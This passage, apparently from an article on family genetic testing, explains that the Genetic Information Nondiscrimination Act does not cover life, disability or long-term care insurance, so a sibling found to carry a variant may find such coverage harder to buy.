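A confirmed finding can also affect insurance. The federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people, but it doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. If a parent's search leads to a variant that a healthy sibling also carries, the sibling could have more trouble buying those kinds of insurance.
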